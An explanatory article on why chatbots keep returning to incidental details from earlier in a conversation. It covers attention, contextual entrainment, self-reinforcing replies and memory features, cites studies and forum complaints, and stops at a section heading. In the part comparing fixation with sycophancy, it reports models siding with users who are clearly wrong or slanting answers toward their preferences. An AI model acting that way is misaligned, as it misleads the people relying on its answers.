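# Why chatbots fixate on details mentioned early in a conversation, and whether users can remove them without starting over

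## What fixation looks like and how a chatbot carries a detail forward

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that write a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model draws on its context: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any notes the product keeps about the user. This lets a user hold a long conversation without repeating everything, but it also means that a detail mentioned in passing can turn up in answers to unrelated requests. Fixation is the repeated use of such a detail where it does not help answer the current request.

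*Strange Repetitive Behavior and Conversation Drift Observed in GPT-5.1*, an undated post on OpenAI's community forum, is a user's account of using GPT-5.1 (released 12 November 2025, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1*, 2025). While working with ChatGPT on task cards for a coding agent, the user couldn't find something and wrote that they thought they were going crazy. For the next six hours, ChatGPT began its replies with "you are not going crazy," whatever the request, and stopped only when the user told it to. When the user asked why it kept repeating this, ChatGPT cited the earlier remark, by then hundreds of lines back.

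*Gemini constantly inserts details from dialogue without taking into account the context*, a post on Google's developer forum, contains a similar complaint. If you tell Gemini early on that you plan to become a graphic designer, the user wrote, it ties every later answer to that plan. If you then mention that you love cats, it explains how cats can help in graphic design.

These are anecdotes. Neither post includes the conversation itself, and the Gemini user offers the design career "as an example", so the exchange about the cat may be an illustration rather than a record. Most people who post on such forums have run into trouble, so the posts show what users complain about but not how common the behaviour is.

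The GPT-5.1 report is harder to interpret because training can make a model repeat certain phrases out of habit. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the announcement of a later model, reproduces GPT-5.2 Instant's answer to someone who asked why they could not find love in San Francisco. The answer began by assuring the user that "you're not broken", which the question had not suggested. Another GPT-5.2 user complained in *Overcorrection in v5.2 is abusive* that "you're not crazy" kept coming back after a discussion of doctors who had blamed a physical problem on mental illness. Two people using successive models got almost the same sentence, so the wording may well have come from training, with the user's remark only triggering it. Such habits can also appear without a trigger. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly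 put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, and attributes this to the incentives that shape a model's behaviour. One way to check whether a remark caused a phrase is to make the same later requests in a conversation that lacks the remark. If the phrase still appears, the remark did not cause it. Neither of the two ChatGPT users mentions trying this.

### What the model receives at each turn

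A language model keeps nothing between one reply and the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, the interface is stateless by default, so the programmer's software has to send the full conversation with each request. OpenAI likewise calls each request to its models "independent and stateless", and a forum user quotes Google's documentation for Gemini to the same effect in *Does deleting the "Thinking" block in Google AI Studio affect the next response?*

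*Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) describes how most chat products keep a transcript of the user's messages and the model's replies, and send all of it to the model with each new message. By the fortieth message, the model receives thirty-nine earlier messages and thirty-nine replies along with the new request, so it processes a stray remark from the second message again. The model has no separate record to check the transcript against. Anthropic points out that a programmer can write the earlier "assistant" messages instead of Claude, and Claude will continue from them.

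Some services now store the conversation on their own servers, so the programmer sends only the newest message, but the model still receives the earlier text. OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in a linked chain of replies as input, even when the programmer sends only a reference to the previous reply.

Inside the model, a mechanism by the name of attention sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. For the position it is working on, the model computes a list of numbers, the query. Each token in the context has a list of its own, the key, and a further list, the value, which holds the information that the token can pass on. The closer the match between query and key, the larger the token's weight:

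weight of token *j* = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) ÷ Σᵢ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*)

Here *q*·*k* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, *d* is the length of each list, and the sum in the divisor runs over all the tokens available at that point, so the weights add up to one. The model then blends the values in proportion to their weights. It does this many times in parallel in each of its many layers.

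In the standard design, every earlier token gets some weight, because an exponential is never zero. Some models save computation by limiting certain layers to recent or selected text. Training teaches the model to give irrelevant text a tiny weight, and it usually does, or long conversations would be unusable. But the formula has no rule that drops a remark once the subject changes, and it doesn't measure elapsed time. The six hours in the GPT-5.1 report felt long to the user, but the model processed only the text exchanged in that time, which may have been short.

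*OP-Bench* (January 2026), a test of chatbots that store information about their users, provides some direct evidence of misplaced attention. Across its tasks, models gave substantially more attention to the stored information than to the user's question, even after correction for the difference in length. This finding concerns stored notes, not remarks made in the same chat. Attention weights are also only a partial guide to causes, since a token can receive a lot of weight and still change little in the reply.

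### Where a detail can survive

A detail the user typed once may end up in several parts of the context, so deleting it from one may leave it in the others. It is in the user's own message, and it may also be in the model's replies. If ChatGPT had opened twenty replies with its reassurance, the transcript would have held the user's figure of speech once and the chatbot's answer to it twenty times, and the product would have sent all of that back to the model with the next request.

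Thinking blocks are harder to see. Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking* defines a thinking block as a record of the reasoning Claude may produce while working on a response. Programs that use Claude send these blocks back with each exchange. The blocks are encrypted, so they may contain a remark Claude considered that a person inspecting the transcript cannot read. According to Anthropic's developer guide, also called *Preserved thinking*, anyone who removes personal data from a conversation should also remove every thinking block after the data first appears. An older guide, Anthropic's *Context windows*, describes the system as discarding earlier thinking automatically, which is no longer true of the newest models. OpenAI offers developers a similar setting that gives the model the available reasoning from earlier turns.

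A model can take in only so much text at once. When a conversation grows very long, some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages, so an early remark disappears without the user asking. Others use compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's version can summarise the older turns and keep the latest ones word for word. An early passing remark then survives only if the summary includes it, and it may lose the surrounding text that showed it was a joke or an aside.

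A detail can also outlast the chat through memory, the information that a product stores about a user and adds to later conversations. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) describe a simple version they built at Google DeepMind for an experiment in which 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. For one group, the researchers had a model summarise the conversations at the end of each day and added the summary to the chatbot's instructions for the next day. They asked the model for details "as granular as possible", and gave the example of noting that a user "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" rather than just that the user likes fondue. An instruction like that could lead the chatbot to treat a passing remark from the first day as an established fact about the user on the fifth.

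Complaints about memory closely resemble the two forum posts. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on the blog mdcramer, wrote that a single question from two months earlier can keep returning as though it were a deep interest, with "undue mentions in perpetuity." In Tom's Guide's *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, a journalist said she asked for a chicken recipe and got a time-saving one because she had a book fair coming up in September. Google acknowledges the problem. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a paper on the Gemini feature that draws on a user's email, photos and past chats, calls it "tunnel vision". Its examples include a trip to Australia that Gemini plans around coffee shops because the user likes them, and a user who asks which socks to buy and sees only running socks because they have a marathon ahead. In the launch announcement,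 *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) warned users to expect some "over-personalization", by which he meant connections between unrelated topics.

Starting a new conversation does not clear such cases, though it does clear a remark made in a single chat. The Gemini user complains about a single chat and describes mentioning the design career at its beginning, so the detail is in the transcript.

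### Proper use and neighbouring faults

People usually want a chatbot to use what they have told it. Someone who mentions a shellfish allergy while talking about something else can reasonably expect a restaurant recommendation an hour later to take it into account. A user's plan to become a graphic designer should affect advice on which course to take, but not the reply to a remark about a cat. The chatbot should use a detail if it helps with the current request, no matter how casually or how long ago the user mentioned it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), which introduces another test of stored preferences, treats this as deciding when and how to use a memory, rather than merely restating it.

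Akbulut and colleagues' instructions to their personalised chatbots include an example of how to judge which user details are relevant. If a user who recently graduated in mathematics and practises Buddhism wants career advice, the degree is the more relevant fact. The instructions also tell the chatbot to "not fixate on a single user detail across multiple turns", especially once the topic has shifted. This shows that the designers foresaw the problem, but not how often it occurs.

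The same instructions ask the chatbot to use details without announcing them, for instance by suggesting the library as a good, quiet place to study without mentioning that the user likes quiet places. This reads more naturally when done well, but it can also produce fixation that the user cannot spot. In a comment in the Berkman Klein Center's *Your Chatbot has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* (2026), Josh Joseph imagines a person who mentions being stressed about money and weeks later asks for career advice. The chatbot steers them towards better-paid jobs over ones that might suit them better, and they never learn why. It is hard to say whether this example fits the definition of fixation, because money worries are relevant to choosing a career. Some users would want the chatbot to consider those worries and to tell them it was doing so.

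A chatbot can also lose a detail it should have kept. Venkatachary describes a user who tells Gemini that they don't usually eat steak and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. One product can have both faults, and fixing one can worsen the other. A chatbot that gives less weight to passing remarks will also miss more allergies that users mention in passing. Barry and Hines use the term "context pollution" for outdated, contradictory or irrelevant text that keeps influencing replies, and they attribute it to a model "struggling to know what it should forget."

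Fixation is different from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users to please them. A chatbot that ties a cat to graphic design is not agreeing with anything the user said. The two are easy to confuse because personal information can increase both. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports on a study that used two weeks of real conversations, in which the added context made four of five models more agreeable. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured irrelevant personalization and sycophancy separately in 13 models. The tests for irrelevant personalization used questions whose answers do not depend on who is asking, such as school arithmetic, and for some of these a second model scored each reply for needless references to the user. The tests for sycophancy checked whether the model sided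 with users who were clearly in the wrong or slanted its answer towards their preferences. Profiles and stored conversations worsened irrelevant personalization by an average of 45.9% and sycophancy by an average of 61.7%. The "you are not going crazy" replies probably involve both faults, since they attach a comforting phrase to a remark that needed no comfort.

There are three main explanations for why a model might hold on to an incidental detail. One is that any word in the context makes its own reappearance more likely, even if it is irrelevant. Another is that the model's replies keep the detail going, since each mention becomes part of the text the model uses to write the next reply. The model may also judge relevance poorly and mistake an aside for a lasting interest or a standing request. All three could happen in the same conversation, but they point to different remedies. If a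 word is more likely to recur just because it is present, telling the model to drop the subject adds another mention of it. If the model's replies keep the detail going, deleting only the user's remark will not be enough. If the model is misjudging relevance, a clear instruction might work. It worked for the GPT-5.1 user, but when the GPT-5.2 user asked the model to stop saying "you're not crazy", it promised never to discuss their mental state again.

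## The view that any word in the context pulls on the model

A passing mention of cats may raise the chance that cats come up again, even if the chatbot does not treat the remark as important. On this view, fixation begins in how the model scores possible next words rather than in how it interprets the remark.

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that in all five language models they tested, a token became more probable because it had appeared earlier in the context, whether or not it was relevant. They called this contextual entrainment.

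### How strong the pull is

Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, known as a logit. It then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Entrainment is the change in a token's logit:

rise for token *t* = logit of *t* with the context − logit of *t* without it

Suppose an earlier mention raises the logit of "cat" by 2 and leaves every other logit unchanged. The odds of "cat" (its probability divided by the probability of everything else) grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A 1% chance that "cat" is the next word becomes about 7%, and a 30% chance becomes about 76%. A chance of one in 100,000 becomes about seven in 100,000, so "cat" will still almost certainly not appear.

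Niu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and four of Meta's Llama models on 15 kinds of simple fact, such as the capitals of countries and the colours of fruit. Each prompt was a short context followed by a question for the model to complete, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside. The context was a true statement about a similar fact, a true statement about something else, or a single random word. The table shows the average results for Llama-3.1-8B.

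| Context before the question about mangoes | Word tracked | Rise in its logit | Its average probability | Change in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "On the inside, bananas are white." | white | 4.08 | 0.48% to about 3% | +0.75 |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Ottawa | 4.92 | 0.008% to 0.25% | −1.23 |
| "Promotion" | Promotion | 4.01 | 0.034% to 0.35% | −1.17 |

(The sentences are examples, and the figures are averages over all 15 kinds of fact.)

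The random word provides the strongest evidence because its meaning can't explain the rise. Nothing about mangoes makes "Promotion" a better answer, yet its logit rose in every model, by amounts ranging from 1.4 in GPT-2 XL to 4.3 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama model was trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, so that training does not remove the effect. Earlier research had shown that models will continue a sequence they have already seen once its opening words reappear. Entrainment happens without that cue, so a remark could affect replies to later messages that look nothing like it.

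Meaning does affect the size of the pull. When the context was false ("Japan is in Africa", before a question about Greece), the false word's logit rose by 4.7 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3.7 for the matching word in a true statement. The rise was also larger for false statements in the other four models. Users' passing remarks about themselves seldom contradict anything the model has learned, so the figure for true statements is probably the better guide to fixation.

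The same sensitivity to context can also help, and a model without it would lose some of this benefit. When completing a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina, Llama-3.1-8B favoured words such as "love" and "football", but it favoured "Spanish" if a sentence about Russians speaking Russian came first.

### Switching off attention heads

Niu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that produce the effect. A model runs many attention calculations in parallel, each called an attention head, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. They gave each head an on-off switch and used an optimisation procedure to find a small set whose removal most favoured the right answer over the distracting word.

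For questions about capital cities, the procedure picked out 36 heads. In one example, the prompt stated that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. The intact model ranked Berlin second and Moscow fourth among possible next tokens. With the 36 heads turned off, Berlin dropped to 53rd and Moscow to 68th. Across the capital-city questions set aside for testing, the context raised the distracting word's logit by 4.2 in the intact model and by 0.1 in the altered one. The altered model could still translate, correct spelling and do arithmetic, with small losses in accuracy.

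This is good evidence that a limited set of components causes much of the pull, but it is less clear how general those components are. Niu and colleagues found a different set for each kind of fact, ranging from about 3% to 11% of the heads, and concluded that the sets are specific to the task. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, revised that conclusion. They searched for the 80 heads that did most to reduce the pull across 19 kinds of relation, and then repeated the search for each kind separately. Of the 80 shared heads, 75 turned up in at least one of the separate searches. So the sets seem to share a common core of heads, with others added for particular kinds of fact.

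Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found that whole sentences in the context also became more likely to appear again. Turning off a shared 2% to 4% of the attention heads roughly halved that effect in six models. Chatbot users can't do this themselves, since it requires access to the model's internal workings.

### Irrelevant text in older and newer models

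Researchers were studying the effects of irrelevant text before entrainment had a name. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school mathematics problems and inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question, such as the shoe size of somebody's neighbour. They tested two OpenAI models, Codex and GPT-3.5. Of the problems the models could solve in their original form, they solved every variant of no more than 18%. This is a strict standard, because each problem had hundreds of variants. The models' accuracy depended on how much wording the added sentence shared with the problem, but hardly at all on which numbers it contained.

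Irrelevant text still lowers newer models' scores, though how much depends heavily on the task. The test closest to an ordinary chat is in *Lost in the Noise* (2026), where Lee, Jo and colleagues added a randomly chosen conversation between a user and a chatbot to problems from 11 existing tests. All seven models did worse, and their average scores fell by 16% to 29%. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average fell from 77.8 to 62.5. Its score dropped a little on competition mathematics (87.7 to 83.3) but far more on retail tasks that required it to use software tools (74.8 to 40.0). However, a whole unrelated conversation is far more text than a passing remark, and the scores count wrong answers rather than needless references to the earlier chat.

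*When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) counted how many correct answers about when companies were founded became wrong once irrelevant text was present. In one group of questions, half of GPT-5's correct answers became wrong (±17 percentage points). For Claude Sonnet 4, the share was between 15% and 66%, depending on the group. Without the irrelevant text, the models had been right only about a quarter to three-fifths of the time in these groups, so some of their correct answers may have been lucky guesses that would have changed on a second attempt anyway.

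Other results are more reassuring. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to short logic problems for models that anyone can download. Most models stayed accurate with 32 such rules, and two of them, gpt-oss:20b and phi4-reasoning:plus, made no mistakes even with 128. The accuracy of deepseek-r1:14b fell to 65% with 64 rules. Logic problems may be an easy case, because a model can check whether each rule applies but has no comparable way to check whether a mention of cats belongs in advice about design.

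Instruction training seems to make models less distractible, at least on questions about simple facts. When Liu and Chu placed a true but unhelpful statement before each question, the accuracy of the base Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.4% to 44.7%. The instruction-trained version's accuracy fell only from 79.2% to 73.0%, and that of the instruction-trained Mistral-7B did not fall. The large losses in some entrainment studies come from base models, which companies would not offer as chatbots.

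It is harder to say whether larger models are less prone to the problem. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The pull of a false statement fell from 9.69 logits in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest, while the pull of a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. True but unrelated statements are the nearest match to a passing remark, and their pull grew slowly. The fitted curve implies an increase of about 23% for a model ten times the size. These models are old and fairly small, so the curve may not hold for current ones.

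Liu and Chu tested more recent model families, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found that the pull of a repeated sentence generally weakened a little as models grew. In larger models, the context also did more to raise the probability of other sentences on a similar topic. They suggest that small models respond more to the exact words in the context and larger ones more to what the text is about. If that holds for chatbots, a large model might keep returning to the subject of pets without repeating the word "cat".

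### Whether early text has extra weight

In both forum complaints about ChatGPT and Gemini described earlier, the remark was far back in the conversation, so early text may influence the model more than later text does. The entrainment experiments can't confirm or rule this out. Niu and colleagues put the context directly before the question, so it was both the earliest text in the prompt and nearly the most recent. Shi and colleagues also inserted their irrelevant sentence immediately before the question.

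There is a theoretical reason to expect early text to matter more. In the usual model design, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so an early token can influence almost everything that follows, both directly and through later tokens. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, cite earlier mathematical work showing that this makes models more sensitive to tokens near the start.

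A simplified calculation illustrates why early tokens can have an advantage. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and a model has two layers, and at each layer every token draws equally on itself and all the tokens before it. About 5% of what reaches the last position then comes from the first token, 0.7% from the fiftieth and 0.02% from the ninety-ninth. The calculation leaves out that real models spread their attention unevenly and that each token also keeps a direct copy of its own information. Training can strengthen or cancel the early tokens' advantage.

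However, some evidence suggests that early text can get less attention than recent text. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that the first two layers of Llama-2-7B give more attention to recent tokens. Some models also adjust the match between query and key for distance, which can favour recent text. As a chat gets longer, an early remark also shares a fixed total of attention with more and more other text.

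The direct way to test whether a remark's position matters would be to move it to different places in the same conversation and compare the replies. Without such a test, complaints about early details are weak evidence that position matters. The chatbot has also had more turns in which to repeat an early remark, and that repetition alone might lead it to keep mentioning the remark.

#### Attention sinks

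Xiao and colleagues observed that, beyond its first two layers, Llama-2-7B gives a great deal of attention to the first token of a text, even when that token carries little meaning. They named such tokens attention sinks. This finding seems to show that models fixate on the start of a text.

They then tested whether the content of those tokens mattered. When Llama-2-13B processed a book with only the most recent 1,024 tokens available, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40, and replacing those first four with line breaks gave 5.60. The model needed something in the opening positions, but line breaks worked almost as well as the original words.

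Because attention weights must add up to one, an attention head has to put its weight somewhere even when nothing in the text is useful to it. The first token is a convenient place because every later token can attend to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) adds that the first token's value, the information it passes on, is unusually small, so a head can give it most of the weight with little effect on the head's output.

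Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B goes to the first position, which usually holds a marker for the start of the text. When they replaced "greatest" with "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model without the marker. This concentration of attention, called a sink, therefore tends to limit the influence of ordinary words, including those in an early remark.

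Researchers disagree about whether sinks are empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, cites recent work suggesting that the sink holds information about the whole input and affects what the model writes. Even so, that would not make a user's early remark a sink, because in most chat products the developer's instructions come before the user's first message, which puts the remark far from the first token.

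### What a rise in probability leaves unexplained

The main weakness of this view is that a context can make a word more likely without making the model write a whole reply about it. In Niu and colleagues' tests on capital cities, the context lifted the distracting word from about 1,757th place to 38th on average, but the right answer stayed in first place. Even after a rise of 4 logits, the random word in Llama-3.1-8B had only about one chance in 300 of coming next.

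The best answer to that objection is probably that small chances can add up over a long reply. If a word had the same 0.35% chance at each of 300 positions, it would appear at least once in about 65% of replies, compared with 10% at the original 0.034%. But the researchers measured the probability at a single position, where the question called for a particular kind of answer. Most positions in a sentence allow only a few possible words, and a stray noun would not fit.

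Entrainment is also likely to matter more when a request has no single right answer. If a user asks for the capital of Nigeria, one answer is much more probable than the rest, and a small boost to another word's probability rarely changes the result. The same boost could change the response to a request for ideas or a friendly opening line, because many continuations are plausible.

The word "cat" alone isn't enough to produce an explanation of how cats can help in graphic design. The model has to connect the two subjects and maintain the connection for several sentences. The topic-level effect that Liu and Chu measured may partly explain this, but they measured the probability of sentences they had chosen in advance, not what a chatbot writes about.

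Irrelevant text can also make a model's answers worse in ways that have little to do with copying. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put "Computers are useful" before a sentence about the capital of Germany, and the model's logit, or raw score, for "Berlin" fell by 1.1. They traced such losses across their tests mainly to attention heads that drew less support for the right answer from the question itself. None of the 20 heads most involved belonged to the set responsible for entrainment. A passing remark could therefore make an answer worse without appearing in it. Their experiments used basic models with about 7 billion parameters and did not include conversations.

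Entrainment can explain only part of the GPT-5.1 complaint. The user wrote about going crazy, which would have made "crazy" more likely in the next reply. But ChatGPT responded with a reassurance, and a pull towards words already in the context doesn't explain why. After that first reply, the exact phrase "you are not going crazy" was in the transcript, and entrainment could then act on the whole phrase.

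## The view that the model's own replies keep a detail alive

On this view, ChatGPT's own reassurances did more than the GPT-5.1 user's remark to keep "you are not going crazy" in the conversation. Once the model mentions a detail in a reply, that reply would become an example of how the assistant answers in this conversation, making another mention more likely. Each new mention would add another example. After ten such replies, the transcript would contain eleven mentions, and deleting the user's remark would leave the model's ten in place.

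Suppose, as an invented example, that each copy of the detail in the transcript adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the next reply mentions it. With only the user's remark in the transcript, the first mention would take ten replies on average. The second would take five more and the third about three more, and once there were ten copies, every reply would mention the detail. But about 35% of conversations would go ten replies without a mention. A loop like this could therefore cause severe fixation in some conversations and none in others that began the same way.

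But repetition alone doesn't prove a loop. If the user's remark by itself gave every reply a 90% chance of mentioning the detail, ten replies would contain about nine mentions even if earlier replies had no effect on later ones. To test for a loop, researchers have to change the model's earlier replies, keep the user's messages the same and see whether later replies change.

### Adding copies of a reply

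In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted replies in conversations. A user asked a question, the assistant gave the planted reply, and the same exchange repeated several times before the user asked once more. The researchers varied the number of repeats. For comparison, they also had the user suggest an answer once. One set of tests used 95 open-ended questions that real people had asked chatbots. The table shows the average number of different replies each model gave in 50 attempts at a question.

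| What the model had already seen | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier answer | 48.5 | 42.4 | 49.4 |
| An answer suggested once by the user | 46.4 | 42.1 | 28.1 |
| The same answer in two earlier replies | 46.4 | 39.0 | 33.8 |
| The same answer in five earlier replies | 45.6 | 17.8 | 7.9 |

Extra copies made a large difference to Claude and Gemini and almost none to GPT-4.1. For Gemini, one suggestion from the user narrowed the replies more than two copies in the assistant's turns did, so the assistant's copies don't seem to have a special effect, and their number matters more. After seeing one reply five times, Gemini gave the same answer word for word in 44 of 50 attempts when asked whether people would buy a pill that promised a flat stomach in three days.

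Repeating a planted mistake also increased its effect. Across six multiple-choice tests, one planted mistake lowered the scores of three small models by 10% to 42%, and five copies lowered them by 24% to 62%. Nam and colleagues looked only at the questions that models got wrong on a graduate-level science test with four options per question. After two copies of a planted mistake, 45% of Gemma-2-2B's wrong answers matched it, and after ten copies 98% did. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. All seven models tested matched the planted mistake more often after ten copies than after two.

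These tests are the closest evidence that repeating a detail makes the model more likely to repeat it again. But the user in these conversations keeps asking the same question and never objects to the answer, so it is reasonable for the model to give it again. In the forum complaints, the detail appeared in answers to different requests, and the tests don't show that earlier mentions have the same effect there.

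### Taking replies out of real conversations

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) removed replies instead. They took 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges each, on subjects such as coding, business and creative writing. Four models answered the users' messages again: Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. Each model answered once with the full conversation and once with each of four reduced versions. GPT-5 then judged which reply was better and which stayed more on topic, or declared a tie. One of the researchers checked 80 of these verdicts and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on staying on topic.

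The table counts the models that had no clear drop in performance, or only a small one, with the reduced version.

| What the model received besides the new message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, with each reply cut to a one-sentence summary | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the latest exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
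| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The version with placeholders is the most useful for studying fixation because it keeps everything the user wrote. A passing remark stays in the context and only the model's repetitions of it disappear, so any difference comes from the replies. The version that keeps only the latest exchange also removes an early remark, so it can't separate the effect of the remark from the effect of the replies.

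Removing the model's earlier replies had mixed results. Huang and colleagues found that 36.4% of the users' later messages were self-contained, such as a request to describe a film that Christopher Nolan never made. On these messages, Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 did about equally well with and without their earlier replies. On follow-up messages, the responses written without the earlier replies won only about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2. Some of the other comparisons were ties, but the earlier replies clearly helped with many follow-ups.

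In the main test, the earlier replies came from the original chats, and other models had often written them. The researchers therefore repeated the test with each model's own replies. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS now did better without their earlier replies, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still gave better answers with them. The researchers also told GPT-5 to look for repetitive phrases when judging whether a reply stayed on topic, so the on-topic score comes closest to measuring fixation. For Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, that score was similar with and without the earlier replies. Harmful self-repetition may be too rare in ordinary chats to change the average score, or the loss of useful history may have cancelled out the gain from reducing repetition.

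Summaries did better than placeholders. They made the typical new reply about 25% shorter, and Huang and colleagues found that full histories often led models to go back over earlier answers. A one-sentence summary is also less likely to contain an incidental detail, though the researchers didn't count such details.

#### What the models carried forward

Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 of GPT-5.2's replies in 150 conversations for context pollution. They use the term more narrowly than Barry and Hines do, for harm that comes from the model's own earlier replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 found it in 14.3% of the replies and 39.3% of the conversations. The most common kind was sticking to an earlier task or storyline after the user had asked for something else.

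In one example, a user asked for code to plot data with UMAP, a method that turns complex data into a two-dimensional map. GPT-5.2's code measured the distance between data points with a setting called "jaccard". When the user later asked for t-SNE, another mapping method, GPT-5.2 copied the setting into the new code. Huang and colleagues say this is a bug because the setting is incompatible with the t-SNE software. When they removed the earlier replies, the model wrote the t-SNE code without the setting. The setting came from the model's own code, so a reply can start the problem as well as prolong it.

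In another example, closer to the repeated reassurance, a user asked Qwen3-4B what a program for storing recipes should include. The model's reasoning listed about 30 ideas, most of them beginning with "Also". Two turns later the user asked about reviews, and the list grew to more than 50. Without the earlier replies in its context, the model reasoned briefly and gave an organised answer. The user had done nothing to invite this habit. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases show that a verbal habit can build on itself but not how often this happens.

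Huang and colleagues also tested whether the length of the earlier replies caused the pollution. For the 96 replies with the three most common kinds of pollution, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The pollution disappeared in all 96 cases. That rules out length as the main cause, but the test partly guaranteed this result, because a passage from Wikipedia contains no earlier code or storyline to carry forward. In one case GPT-5.2 treated the filler as its own work and apologised for its "earlier replies", which it described as garbage text.

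#### A filter for earlier replies

Since some messages need the earlier replies and others don't, Huang and colleagues built a filter that decides each time. A small statistical model estimates the chance that the full history would produce the better answer, and the filter subtracts a penalty for length:

score = P(full history gives the better answer) − λ × (length of earlier replies ÷ average length)

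The number λ sets how heavily length counts. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the filter keeps all the earlier replies. Otherwise, it replaces them with placeholders. On GPT-5.2, the filter preserved more than 99% of the full history's performance with 87% of the tokens.

The filter is less precise than that result suggests. Its predictions scored 0.61 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and its overall result is high partly because it keeps the replies so often. It also wasn't designed to find a repeated detail. It would remove the model's mentions of a design career only when it removed all of the model's earlier replies, and the user's own mention would stay.

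### Early guesses that distort later answers

Some of the clearest evidence that a model's own replies can mislead it comes from tasks with a right answer. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) split each problem into pieces and had the user reveal one piece per message, a method from Laban and colleagues' work on early wrong guesses. The model replied to each message, often guessing from incomplete information.

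On 103 school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B was right 90.2% of the time when it received each problem whole. Its accuracy fell slightly, to 87.4%, when it received the problem as reordered pieces in one message, and to 65.9% when the pieces came in separate messages with its own replies in between. The model had the same facts by the end in every case, so most of the loss came from spreading the problem over a conversation.

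Lin and colleagues then replaced each of those replies with equally long filler such as "Received. Acknowledged." Accuracy rose from 65.9% to 80.6%, which closes about 60% of the gap to the whole-problem score. This is stronger evidence than a judge's preference because the researchers changed only the content of the model's replies and checked the answers against known solutions.

They also compared how much attention the final answer paid to the user's facts and to the model's earlier commitments, meaning its guesses and premature conclusions:

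attention ratio = log(average attention to the user's facts ÷ average attention to the model's commitments)

The ratio was 1.45. The user's facts received about four times as much attention per token, but the model often got the answer wrong. The earlier commitments evidently could cause errors without getting most of the attention. Lin and colleagues treat the ratio only as a description, partly because the user always supplied the relevant facts in their tests, so the ratio can't separate the effect of relevance from the effect of who was speaking.

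A more direct test hid the commitments from the model. In the 324 of 537 cases where the model had rated its earlier wrong answer at least as likely as the right one, hiding the commitments clearly shifted its preference towards the right answer. In the other 213, hiding them changed almost nothing. Earlier replies therefore seem to do harm specifically in conversations where the model has already settled on a wrong answer.

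#### Whether the model trusts its own words more

Some results suggest that models give more weight to their own statements than to the user's, which would make the loop especially strong. When Lin and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a whole problem and added a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.0% if the wrong answer appeared as the assistant's earlier solution and to 63.1% if it appeared as a hint from the user. They warn against reading this as a measure of trust, because the wording and placement of the wrong answer also differed between the two cases.

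Nam and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether models give their own replies more weight than the user's words. On controversial claims, models switched sides in 28% of attempts when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, and in 18% when it came from the user. On coding problems, a wrong suggestion from the user reduced accuracy by 45%, while five wrong replies from the model reduced it by 36%. Even if the model doesn't prefer its own words, the loop could continue simply because its replies contain ten copies of a detail to the user's one.

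#### Training a model to recover

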